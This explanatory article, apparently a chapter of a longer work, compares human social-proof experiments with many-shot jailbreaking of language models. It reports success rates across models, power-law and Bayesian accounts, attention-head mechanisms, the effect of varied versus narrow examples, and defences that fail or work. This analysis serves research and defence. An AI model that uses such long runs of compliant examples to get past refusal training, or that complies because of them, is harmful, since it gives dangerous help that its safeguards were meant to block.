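Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona often take small pieces of fossil wood. Researchers put marked pieces along the paths and varied the sign at the entrance. When the sign said that many other visitors had taken wood, 7.92% of the pieces disappeared, compared with 1.67% when it asked visitors not to take any. The popular book *Yes!* (Goldstein, Martin and Cialdini, 2008) gives a rate of 2.92% without a sign, which suggests that the first sign increased theft, although it was meant to prevent it.

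The two park signs differed both in what they conveyed about other visitors' behavior and in what they conveyed about approval. In *Do the right thing: But only if others do so* (2009), Bicchieri and Xiao compared the effects of these two kinds of information. They used the dictator game, in which one participant divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Before deciding, some participants learned what most earlier players had done, some learned what most thought one should do, and some learned both. When the two conflicted, participants' choices followed what they expected others to do, and their beliefs about what others thought was right had no significant further effect.

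This seems to contradict the swept-litter study, in which a sign of disapproval had the stronger effect. It also differs from the review by Chapman and colleagues, which found that giving was more closely related to beliefs about what others approve of than to beliefs about what they do. One possible reason is that stating an opinion takes little effort. Players in the dictator game who call for fairness and then keep the money give others a reason to doubt that they mean it, whereas somebody had made the effort to sweep the garage.

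People may also follow bad examples more readily than good ones. In *Contagion of pro- and anti-social behavior among peers and the role of social proximity* (2019), Eugen Dimant let participants give money to a charity or take money from it after learning what their peers had done. Taking spread more than giving, especially among participants who felt they had something in common.

Bicchieri, Dimant, Gächter and Nosenzo tracked such behaviour over repeated rounds in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (2022). Among strangers, compliance declined quickly because participants copied violations and ignored people who complied. When participants felt some connection to one another, they copied both kinds of example, and the decline stopped. The outcome therefore depends on how much weight people give to good and bad examples, as well as on the balance between them.

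All these people copied the kind of act they had seen or heard about. In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg tested whether people who see signs that one rule has been broken are more likely to break a different one. They left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox with a five-euro note visible inside. When the area was clean, 13% of passers-by stole it. That rose to 27% when there was graffiti on the mailbox and 25% when there was litter on the ground. Nobody had seen a theft, so the thieves can't have been copying one. They may have concluded that people there don't follow rules, or that they were unlikely to get caught.

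### Overriding a rule or reading it differently

When people have no view on a matter, they can follow others without giving up a principle, as pedestrians do when they look up because others are looking at the sky. Believing in a rule gives people a reason to resist following others who break it, and the experiments suggest that how well they resist depends largely on what is at stake.

Littering is a minor offence, and slightly more than half of the visitors to the garage littered in the worst condition. Stealing is more serious, and more than nine in ten marked pieces of wood stayed in the park despite the sign about thieves. About three-quarters of passers-by left the envelope alone despite the graffiti. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) repeated this type of experiment in Germany, varying how much people stood to gain by breaking the rule, and found that disorder encouraged further violations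 only when little was at stake.

So seeing others break a moral rule can lead some people to break it too, mainly when the rule is minor or they were already tempted. These studies offer little evidence that it makes most people do something they consider seriously wrong. Milgram's participants went further, but their teammates pressured them more directly.

Even the word "overcome" may be too strong. In *Hiding in Plain Sites*, Dear-Ferguson (2025) showed people videos of places with different amounts of litter and asked them how others would react to their littering there. Participants expected more disapproval in a place with a single piece of litter than in one with litter everywhere. This was an online survey and didn't observe behaviour, but it suggests that litter changes what people think the rule is in that place. Someone who drops a handbill there may still believe in the rule against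 littering but think it hardly applies.

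## What does a long run of compliant examples do to a language model?

With a language model, researchers can control exactly how many examples of rule-breaking come before a request. Anthropic did this in an April 2024 research paper and found that harmful answers became more likely as the number of examples grew. The increase followed the same kind of predictable curve that describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples.

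### From a handful of examples to hundreds

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The researchers prepared about 2,500 harmful questions in each of four categories. In each test, Claude 2.0 read between 1 and 205 invented exchanges and then a new question from the same category. The researchers also used Claude 2.0 to classify whether each answer was a refusal, giving it about a dozen labelled answers as examples. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

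| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

According to Anthropic's summary, the attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. "Consistently" here means in every category, not every time. At 205 shots, in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, the model still refused most of the violent or hateful requests, but the attack's success rates were still rising.

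Other behaviour changed after far fewer examples. The researchers also put 568 harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, after examples in which the assistant insulted the user. About 8 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. So the summary about 5 shots fits dangerous requests better than rudeness. People also break minor rules more readily than serious ones, but the difference here may have a simpler explanation. An insult is much the same whatever the question, so a few examples show the model nearly everything it needs to copy.

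To compare models from different companies, the researchers tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a small model from the French company Mistral on yes/no questions about psychopathic traits. After around 128 examples of psychopathic answers, all five models gave such answers nearly every time. Answering "yes" to a personality question doesn't give anyone dangerous information, so this result shows more about how readily models take on a character than about how much harm they would help with.

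A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own software on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier technique that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 reached 2%. The 31% may be too low, because the attack succeeded least in the categories with the fewest examples in the prompts.

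### The power law

Counting successes works badly when they are rare. A test with a few hundred harmful requests will probably record none, whether the model answers one in 10,000 or one in a million. The researchers therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer written in advance. They took the logarithm of this probability and reversed its sign, so the result is 0 when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely.

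Averaged over many questions, this quantity followed a simple law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and α (alpha) is how quickly further examples make it more likely. K is the resistance that would remain after an unlimited number of examples. When K is zero, the law is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

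Suppose, for example, that C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The formula then becomes 4 divided by the square root of the number of shots.

- After 1 shot the result is 4, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−4), or about 2%.
- After 16 shots it is 4/4 = 1, or about 37%.
- After 256 shots it is 4/16 = 0.25, or about 78%.

Every fourfold increase in the number of shots halves the remaining resistance, so each example adds less than the one before. The first 15 extra examples raise the probability by 35 percentage points, and the next 240 raise it by another 41. But as long as K is zero, the probability keeps approaching 100% as examples are added. If K were 1, it could never exceed 37%, however long the prompt.

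These percentages are geometric means of probabilities, because the law averages their logarithms. Very unlikely answers lower a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. If a model had a 1% chance of giving one harmful answer and was certain to give another, the ordinary average would be about 50%, but the geometric mean would be 10%.

The probability also refers to one exact wording. This hardly matters for a yes/no question, but any particular wording of an answer several paragraphs long is extremely unlikely, even if the model is sure to comply. The averages in Anthropic's data for such answers run into the hundreds. For these answers, the law describes how the examples shift the model, but finding out how often it complies requires counting the compliant responses.

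The first 8 shots barely changed the success rates in the table, but the law shows that the log-probabilities were already improving over that range. The effect was too small to show up in a count of successes, so the flat success rates don't imply that the model has a threshold. We can't tell whether a person who holds out against a group for a few rounds is weakening in the same way, because Asch could observe only the answers.

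On some data, the straight line appears only after several shots. The researchers found that a modified formula, which also levels off when there are very few examples, fit those cases better, but it has an extra adjustable number, which makes a closer fit easier to achieve.

### Learning to misbehave and learning trivia

The researchers then looked at tasks unrelated to harm. They gave six sets of questions on logic, common sense and general knowledge to the model that Anthropic later trained into the assistant Claude 2.0. Correct answers became more likely as the number of solved examples in the context grew, and the improvement again followed a power law.

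This supports Anthropic's view of many-shot jailbreaking as a form of in-context learning. If long prompts simply confused the model, or if its training to refuse wore off after many pages, there would be no particular reason for jailbreaking to follow the same kind of curve as trivia. Two other results also support this view. The value of α was similar for all four categories of harmful request, although their content had little in common. Changing the speaker labels altered the starting level but not the rate of learning.

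Anthropic calls the shared curve "some evidence" of a related mechanism. That caution seems right, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many gently falling curves. The argument also needs evidence from the model's internal workings. If the argument is correct, whatever makes the model vulnerable also lets it learn a user's task from examples, so developers who remove the vulnerability could damage that ability.

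Among versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes, the larger ones generally had a higher α and needed fewer examples before they gave harmful answers. Larger models are often better at learning harmless tasks from examples too, so this result is expected if jailbreaking relies on the same ability. But greater size doesn't speed up this kind of learning on every task. On two standard sets of questions, one about common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, older models of different sizes learned from examples at the same rate, although the larger ones were better to begin with.

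### Examples on one topic, a request on another

Graffiti on a mailbox made passers-by more likely to steal from it, although they had not seen a theft. Anthropic tested whether compliance spreads between topics in a similar way by asking Claude 2.0 for help with deception after compliant examples that contained no deception.

The outcome depended on how varied the examples were. The attack failed when all of them came from the discrimination category. For deception requests, examples drawn from every other category worked about as well as examples of deception. For requests in most other categories, varied examples from elsewhere worked less well than examples on the same topic, but success still rose steadily with their number.

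This is hard to explain as copying, since the model had no deceptive answers to copy. A better explanation is that the model picks up a pattern the examples share. A long run of discriminatory answers could come from an assistant with only that failing, but answers that cover violence, illegal goods and discrimination more likely come from an assistant that answers everything.

The result for narrow examples also counts against the idea that any evidence of rule-breaking weakens adherence to every rule. A model that has read dozens of harmful answers on one subject may still refuse a request on another. In the HarmBench test, examples from the same category as the final request worked somewhat better than mixed ones, especially when there were few examples, but the difference was never decisive. No one has run the matching experiment on people, which would compare many violations of one rule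 with the same number spread over several rules.

### What refusal training changes

Claude 2.0 refused at 8 shots because it had already gone through refusal training. To see how this training affects the law, the researchers measured C and α at several points during its two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good conversations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the better ones.

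Both stages raised C, so a harmful answer became much less likely after few or no examples, and the trained model needed more examples before it would comply. Neither stage lowered α, so additional examples still reduced the model's resistance at the same proportional rate.

In the invented case, suppose that training doubles C from 4 to 8. The probability of a harmful answer after one shot falls from about 2% to 0.03%, but an attacker can undo this drop by using four times as many shots. Lowering α would protect the model differently, as the last column of the table shows.

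| Shots | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 8 | α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

With C doubled, the model reaches 78% at 1,024 shots instead of 256. With α halved, it would need 65,536.

The factor of four comes from the choice of α, since doubling C multiplies the required number of shots by 2^(1/α). If α were 0.1, the factor would be 1,024, and the prompt might no longer fit in the model's context. Anthropic accepts that raising C may therefore be enough to protect a model with a limited context. But it worries that contexts keep growing, and that an attacker can lower C again by combining this technique with others.

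Training the model specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts did no better. The researchers trained it on prompts of up to 10 shots, then tested it on prompts of up to 30. C rose again, while α and K stayed about the same. In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak". Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the attack's success far more than any of this training did.

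After enough of this training, examples of harmless answers in the model's context no longer made harmless answers more likely, presumably because the model gave them anyway. But examples of harmful answers still made harmful answers more likely, as they had before. So the training had changed the model's default behavior without teaching it to disregard bad examples.

The tests of specially trained models stopped at 30 shots, so any claim beyond that, including Anthropic's phrase "at all context lengths", assumes that the line continues. The results also concern the training methods of 2023, and the researchers explicitly left open that a different kind of training could lower α or raise K.

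### Success rates since 2024

Models were still vulnerable to many-shot prompts a year later. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on the model's safety and abilities, which included a test drawn from the 2024 research. Under many-shot prompts, the model complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice, almost the same rate as two earlier models, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic added that its protections against the most dangerous uses don't rely on the model's behaviour alone.

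The attack's success rate varies widely among other companies' models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on HarmBench with 32 shots and no added defence. The rate was 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download. In a test with longer prompts, the rate rose with the number of examples but was only 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots.

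The figures for the small models are less certain than their precision suggests. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 39.5% for Qwen at 32 shots in their main results, but only 22.0% in their test with longer prompts, where the rate reaches 39.5% only with more shots. In the same test, Llama's rate peaks at 64 shots, which a power law with K = 0 would not predict.

The low success rates for the larger models don't prove that developers have solved the problem, because a success rate alone can't show which part of the law has changed. A model might comply with only 10% of requests because C is very high, because α is low, or because K sets a limit. With models that users reach over the internet, a separate filter may also have blocked some answers. Resistance to many examples also didn't carry over to other attacks. When the conversation instead escalated gradually towards a harmful request,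 GPT-4o complied 46% of the time on HarmBench and every time on another set of requests.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) found that a few harmful examples in direct question-and-answer form never jailbroke the newer GPT-5.4. Claude 2.0 also refused nearly everything after a few examples of harmful answers, so this result doesn't show what hundreds of examples would do to GPT-5.4.

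*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the number of examples still matters. In its tests of multimodal models, attacks succeeded more often with every increase in the number of harmful examples, in every model and for every type of attack.

Comparing percentages from different studies is risky because they depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three downloadable models and scored the answers in several ways. Attacks that used less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a simple keyword check, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that assessed the content of the answers. The number of attempts also mattered. When the researchers sent ordinary harmful requests 100 times each,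 with no attack, the success rate was still 50% under the stricter judge. The rise within a single study, where the judge and the number of attempts stay the same, is therefore better evidence about the effect of examples than any comparison between Claude 2.0 in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2026.

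## What changes inside the model as the examples accumulate?

Anthropic measured models' inputs and outputs, but several different internal processes could produce the same curve. Researchers have investigated four possible causes: circuits that continue patterns, an implicit inference about what kind of assistant is speaking, a process similar to a brief period of training, and the length of the prompt itself.

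Since the weights stay fixed, the examples must act through the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. Each token has its own long list of these numbers, which every layer revises. The model predicts the next token from the final list for the latest token, so hundreds of earlier exchanges can affect the prediction only by changing that list.

### Circuits that continue a pattern

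Each layer has several attention heads, through which earlier tokens influence later ones. For each token it processes, a head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information, mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. An induction head uses this mechanism to continue a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, gives the example ABCAB, where the natural next token is C.

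1. At the first C, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token just before it. The activations for C now also contain a trace of B.
2. At the second B, the induction head gives most of its weight to the token that has a trace of B, which is C.
3. The head copies information about C into the activations for the second B, and this makes C the likely next token.

If a news article has mentioned Marta Kowalczyk once, the same circuit helps the model predict her surname the next time "Marta" appears. A many-shot prompt doesn't contain the answer to its last request, so the model can't produce that answer by copying literally. But a looser version of the circuit might continue the pattern of a request followed by a compliant answer.

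*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) proposes that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning. Models acquire most of this ability during one short stretch of training, which is also when induction heads form. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability developed at that time too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads impaired in-context learning. The researchers also found induction heads that could complete fairly abstract patterns.

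That evidence depends on how one measures in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. A model can do better on this measure by picking up names and phrases from the text, without learning any task from examples.

In a later study, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found evidence that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for how well models learn tasks from examples. They tested 12 models on prompts with ten solved examples and one new question. A function-vector head's output works as a compact code for the task, such as "name the capital of this country". To find these heads, they recorded each head's average output on a task, then inserted that average while the model read a prompt with the answers shuffled among the examples.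 If the right answer became more likely, the head's output must have contained information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer gave.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads of each kind by replacing their output with an average across tasks. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also seemed to reduce it somewhat, but a few heads were of both kinds. When the researchers disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) lost little more accuracy than they did with random heads disabled.

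Induction heads may still help models develop the ability to learn from examples. Many heads began as induction heads early in training and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction circuit makes the more useful function-vector circuit easier to learn. They studied harmless tasks in models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the idea that the same heads drive many-shot jailbreaking is a guess.

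### How averaging could produce a power law

Anthropic used a simplified model of a single attention head to show how the power law might arise. In this model, all information from the examples must pass through one head on its way to the final question. The head gives every example the same weight, and the rest of its attention goes to a marker at the start of the text. Its output after n examples is then:

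output = c/(n + c) × (content of the marker) + n/(n + c) × (average content of the examples)

Here c is how much attention the marker attracts compared with one example. If c is 4, the marker takes half of the attention after 4 examples, a tenth after 36 and a hundredth after 396. As the marker's share shrinks, the output approaches the average of the examples.

How fast the output settles depends on how much the examples differ. If they are identical, adding more doesn't change their average, so the output changes only because the marker's share shrinks. The distance from the final output then falls in proportion to 1/n, which gives an exponent α of 1.

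When the examples differ, each contributes a part they all share and a part of its own. Anthropic illustrates this with a list that pairs a banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red. Every pair contributes "name the colour", but the first also contributes "say yellow". The individual parts cancel out as the head averages over more pairs, just as a larger survey sample gives a more precise average. With n pairs, the error is proportional to 1/√n, so α is 0.5.

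Anthropic then assumes that small changes in the head's output cause roughly proportional changes in the rest of the network. If so, the probability of a harmful answer approaches its limit at the same rate as the head's output. The assumption is reasonable after many examples, when the output is already close to its limit, but less so after only a few.

Averaging could also explain why narrow examples failed in Anthropic's experiments. If every example is about discrimination, averaging keeps that topic along with the compliance. If the examples vary, averaging leaves mostly compliance because they share little else.

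Anthropic left testing whether anything like this happens in a real model to future work. Until someone does, the derivation mainly shows that a power law is unsurprising wherever a network averages over examples, so finding one is little evidence of which circuit is responsible. Yin and Steinhardt's results weaken the derivation less than one might expect, because Anthropic had function vectors in mind for varied examples. The toy model predicts that identical examples should reach their full effect faster than varied ones, which researchers could test.

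### Inferring what kind of assistant is speaking

Another approach is to set the circuits aside and work out what a good reasoner would conclude from the examples. Suppose a model's training text contains two kinds of assistant, one that refuses harmful requests and one that answers everything. Before any examples, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the assistant in the prompt is the kind that refuses. Suppose also that the kind that answers everything is twice as likely as the other to produce a compliant exchange. By Bayes' theorem, each such exchange then doubles the odds that the assistant is the kind that answers everything.

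After five examples, the compliant assistant has a probability of only 3%. After ten, its probability is about 50%, and after twenty, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1. The evidence grows steadily, but someone who saw only the answers would notice no change at first and then a rapid one.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula for the probability that the model continues the pattern. In slightly different notation, it is:

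P(continuing the pattern) = w × p + (1 − w) × q

w = r × p^(kn) / [r × p^(kn) + (1 − r) × q^(kn)]

The behaviour in the examples would produce another such example with probability p, and the model's usual behaviour would do so with a lower probability, q. The weight w is the current belief in the behaviour shown in the examples. It depends on the prior r (the belief before any examples), the number of examples n, and k, which lets an example count for more or less than one unit of evidence.

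One advantage over a power law is that each parameter has a meaning, so we can ask which ones refusal training changes. It could lower r, so that the model starts out more confident that it is a refusing assistant, or change p, q or k, so that the model learns less from each compliant example.

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models they had trained on artificial text from five random processes. The processes were equally common in the text, and the formula correctly recovered roughly equal priors. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 5% of the examples and used it to predict the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law.

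They then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one only pre-trained and one also trained as an assistant. The assistant training had lowered the prior of the unwanted behaviour on harmful requests and on three sets of questions about undesirable personality traits. But with enough examples, belief in that behaviour still rose to nearly 100%. Arora and colleagues concluded that the training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from the context. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude by fitting a different formula.

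This may be because so little of the total training goes into refusals. In the experiments on artificial text, a small amount of further training on one process mostly changed the priors, while larger amounts also damaged the model's knowledge of the other processes. Larger models needed more of this training. So a developer might be able to use more training to make harmful behaviour harder to learn in context, though the model would lose some of its knowledge.

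However, a formula that describes Bayesian reasoning can fit a model that doesn't reason that way. On seven assistant models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the average errors of the Bayesian law and three non-Bayesian ones were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

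### Predicting the tipping point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests the Bayesian account more rigorously by also changing the activations directly. Its basic formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −3 to about 5%, and 3 to about 95%.

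log-odds of the behaviour = b + γ × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b the log-odds without any, and γ (gamma) the strength of the evidence. If every example counted equally, α would be 0 and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Bayes' theorem doesn't require a higher α, but Bigelow and colleagues allowed one because earlier studies of language models had found that examples have diminishing returns. They assumed that the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), so the total grows roughly in proportion to N^(1−α).

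If, for example, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −6 plus the square root of the number of examples. The last column shows what happens if something else adds 3 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 144 | 6 | 99.8% | 99.99% |

The first 9 examples raise the probability by less than 5 percentage points, although they add as much to the log-odds as the next 27. If training lowered b from −6 to −12, the tipping point would move from 36 examples to 144.

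To add a constant to the log-odds of a real model, Bigelow and colleagues used activation steering. They recorded a model's activations on prompts that ended with an answer typical of some personality and on prompts that ended with the opposite answer. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, and they added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model worked. If m is the multiple and a the model's sensitivity to it, the full formula becomes:

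log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

On this account, steering changes the model's starting belief and examples provide evidence, so their effects should add together. Steering that raises the probability of a behaviour from 5% to 50% after 9 examples should have almost no visible effect after 81, when the behaviour is already nearly certain.

The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answers in the examples fitted one of five personalities, such as that of a narcissist or of someone who believes life has no meaning. The fitting answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

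They fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the results at some steering strengths and used them to predict the results at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the probability to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other small models and one with 70 billion parameters gave similar results, although the largest took on the personalities after only a few examples.

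These predictions are better evidence than a good fit alone, because the formula had to correctly predict the combined effect of two very different interventions. However, they concern yes/no answers about personality, and a model that says "yes" to a callous statement may still refuse to help with a crime. The formula also describes averages over many prompts rather than single answers.

Steering had limits too. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50% even after many examples, probably because it produced activations unlike any the model normally has. Steering had no clear effect in one other model. Bigelow and colleagues think this model may represent beliefs differently, or their method may have failed to find the right direction.

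The belief formula and Anthropic's power law can't both be exactly right. In the invented case, −log P falls to about 0.0025 after 144 examples. With four times as many examples, it would fall to about 0.00000002 under the belief formula, but only halve under a power law with the same α. The two can be hard to distinguish on the data so far, but their predictions for long prompts are very different.

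A third study, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, looked for the two assistants inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. Two clusters described the model's activations under different sets of examples better than one, three or four did, which fits the idea of a safe and a harmful mode. But the clusters might just reflect differences between the prompts, since activations depend on everything in the prompt.

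### Something like a short burst of training

Training a model on examples of compliance can also change it, and Chen and colleagues argue that putting them in the prompt has nearly the same effect. To support this, they tracked the same harmful request as they added more examples before it.

They first recorded the activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on harmful and harmless requests without any examples. They then reduced these long lists of numbers to the two dimensions along which the activations varied most, which gave a map with harmful requests in one region and harmless ones in another. After one example, the fixed request was still in the harmful region, where the models normally refuse. It moved further from that region after 2, 4 and 8 examples, and after 16 it was among the harmless requests.

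The activations clearly change before the answer begins, but this doesn't show that the change causes compliance. In the same study, Qwen still refused most harmful requests with 32 examples. Either the fixed request was unusually easy to shift, or a request's activations can fall on the harmless side of this map and the model can still refuse it.

To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues begin with an exact result from earlier work by Dherin and colleagues. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. Its input is u when the model reads the request alone, and v when the examples come first. With the examples, the layer's output is Wv. The layer would give the same output for the request alone if its weights were:

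W′ = W + W(v − u)uᵀ / (uᵀu)

Here u and v are lists of numbers, and uᵀu is the sum of the squares of the numbers in u. Multiplying W′ by u gives exactly Wv. In this sense, reading the examples is equivalent to changing the weights until the conversation ends.

But such a W′ exists for any context, including a recipe or a page of nonsense. To count as harmful training, the change in weights would have to resemble what real training on the examples does. Real training uses a procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly to make the examples' answers more likely.

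Chen and colleagues connect the two through a first-order approximation, which replaces a curve with a straight line that touches it at one point. For a small training step, the activations move by roughly the size of the step times the rate at which they respond to it. The approximation ignores effects that grow with the square of the step. These are negligible when the step is tiny, but many-shot jailbreaking can turn a firm refusal into a full answer, and that change may require a large step.

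Before the approximation begins, the argument also assumes the equivalence it sets out to establish, by treating the activations after reading the examples as the activations after a training step on them. The formula then averages over the examples, whereas the paper's formula for real training adds them up. With an average, a hundred similar examples would move the model no further than ten, so the formula doesn't explain why longer prompts work better.

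The account may still be roughly right. Researchers could test it by training a copy of a model on the examples and checking whether this moves its activations in the same direction as putting the same examples in the original model's prompt.

Chen and colleagues also used their theory to design a defence that adds one example of a refused request. The refusal cut the success rate of 32 harmful examples against Llama from 63.5% to 4.2% when it was placed right after the harmful request, but only to 42.5% when it was in the middle of the harmful examples and 58.0% when it was at the beginning.

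The simple versions of both theories don't easily explain such a large effect of position. First-order training steps add up to the same total in any order, and so does evidence from independent examples. A refusal placed after the request may lead the model to keep refusing, whatever came before. But the model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so it doesn't refuse every time it reads a refusal.

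### Does the content matter, or only the length?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the context matters more than what the examples contain, whereas all the explanations so far assume that the examples work because of their content. The researchers tested 50 clearly harmful requests on models from the Llama and Qwen families, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

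One experiment compared prompts of the same length, made up of either fewer long examples or more short ones. The success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens and much less on the number of examples. Other experiments replaced the harmful examples with ordinary questions and answers, or with meaningless text. These replacements often worked as well as the harmful examples, and sometimes better, especially on Llama models.

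Anthropic's success rates had risen steadily, but for many of the models Kim and colleagues tested, the rates rose early, then fell, and rose again as the context approached its maximum length. Drawing the examples from several topics didn't help either. Kim and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's examples may have worked differently because another model had written them for the study, whereas their own came from public datasets that the models might have seen before.

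However, the prompts in these comparisons also included an instruction urging the model to misbehave. When Kim and colleagues paired harmful examples with a safe instruction instead, the attack mostly failed, though it succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. So the experiments with filler show that a long context can make a model more likely to follow a harmful instruction already in the prompt. They don't show that meaningless text would have any effect alone. In Anthropic's basic experiments, the examples themselves pushed the model towards compliance.

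Refusal training may also have hidden the effect of harmful content. Before assistant training, harmful examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate more than harmless ones did, as expected if content matters. After assistant training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had specifically trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Harmful examples might therefore both encourage compliance and trigger the model's defenses, while harmless text does neither, so two prompts could have the same success rate for different reasons.

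Arora and colleagues found independent evidence that length itself has some effect. Many models' predictions deteriorated near the end of their maximum context, so the researchers left out the last tenth of it. A model that handles very long texts badly may also apply its refusal training less reliably in them. That could explain the late rise in Kim and colleagues' results, but not why Claude 2.0 was already answering some harmful requests after 32 examples, far below its context limit.

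Length alone also can't explain why the success rate changes with the content of the examples when their number is fixed. *Posterior Reweighting* used eight examples and varied how many were harmful. As the number of harmful examples rose from two to eight, the success rate of text-based attacks rose on all seven models in the study. It rose from 12% to 36% on GPT-5.4 and from 17% to 40% on Gemini 3.5. With no examples, the rate on GPT-5.4 was 11%, barely lower than with two harmful ones.

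Anthropic's test with narrow examples supports the same conclusion, since a long run of discriminatory answers didn't make Claude 2.0 help with deception. The content of the examples therefore matters in at least some models and attacks. Kim and colleagues may still be right that it matters little in others, though they acknowledge that they don't know what happens inside the models.

### Which explanations can be true together?

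Most of these explanations describe the model at different levels in Marr's sense, so they answer different questions. The Bayesian laws describe what the examples are evidence for and how strongly a model should respond to them. Implicit training is a proposed procedure, and attention heads are the parts that might carry it out. For example, a function-vector head could average the examples, the average could shift the activations for the final request, and the resulting answers could resemble a Bayesian reasoner's.

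Steering gives some support to this combined picture because changing the activations can affect the answers in the same way as changing the evidence, at least for personality questions. The drift that Chen and colleagues measured could be the same kind of change in activations on harmful requests.

But the two studies looked at different directions in the activations. The direction in Bigelow and colleagues' study separates one personality from its opposite, so movement along it suggests the model is taking on another character, whereas Chen and colleagues' map separates harmful from harmless requests, so movement across it suggests the same assistant no longer treats the request as harmful. Similarly, people who litter in a dirty garage may care less about the rule, or they may think it hardly applies there. Researchers could measure both directions in one model and see which better predicts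 its answers.

Some claims within each level conflict. Induction heads and function-vector heads are rival candidates for the main component, and Yin and Steinhardt's evidence favours function-vector heads for learning tasks from examples. The power law and the belief formula make different predictions for very long prompts.

The sharpest conflict is over whether the content of the examples or the length of the prompt changes the model's behavior. If any long text had the same effect as examples of compliance, the examples wouldn't be acting as evidence, and the comparison with social proof would fail. Results with a fixed number of examples make that unlikely as a general rule, but length could still add to the effect of content. An experiment to separate the two would have to compare harmful, harmless and meaningless text of the same length in tokens, with no instruction to misbehave.

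## Do language models also follow reported majorities?

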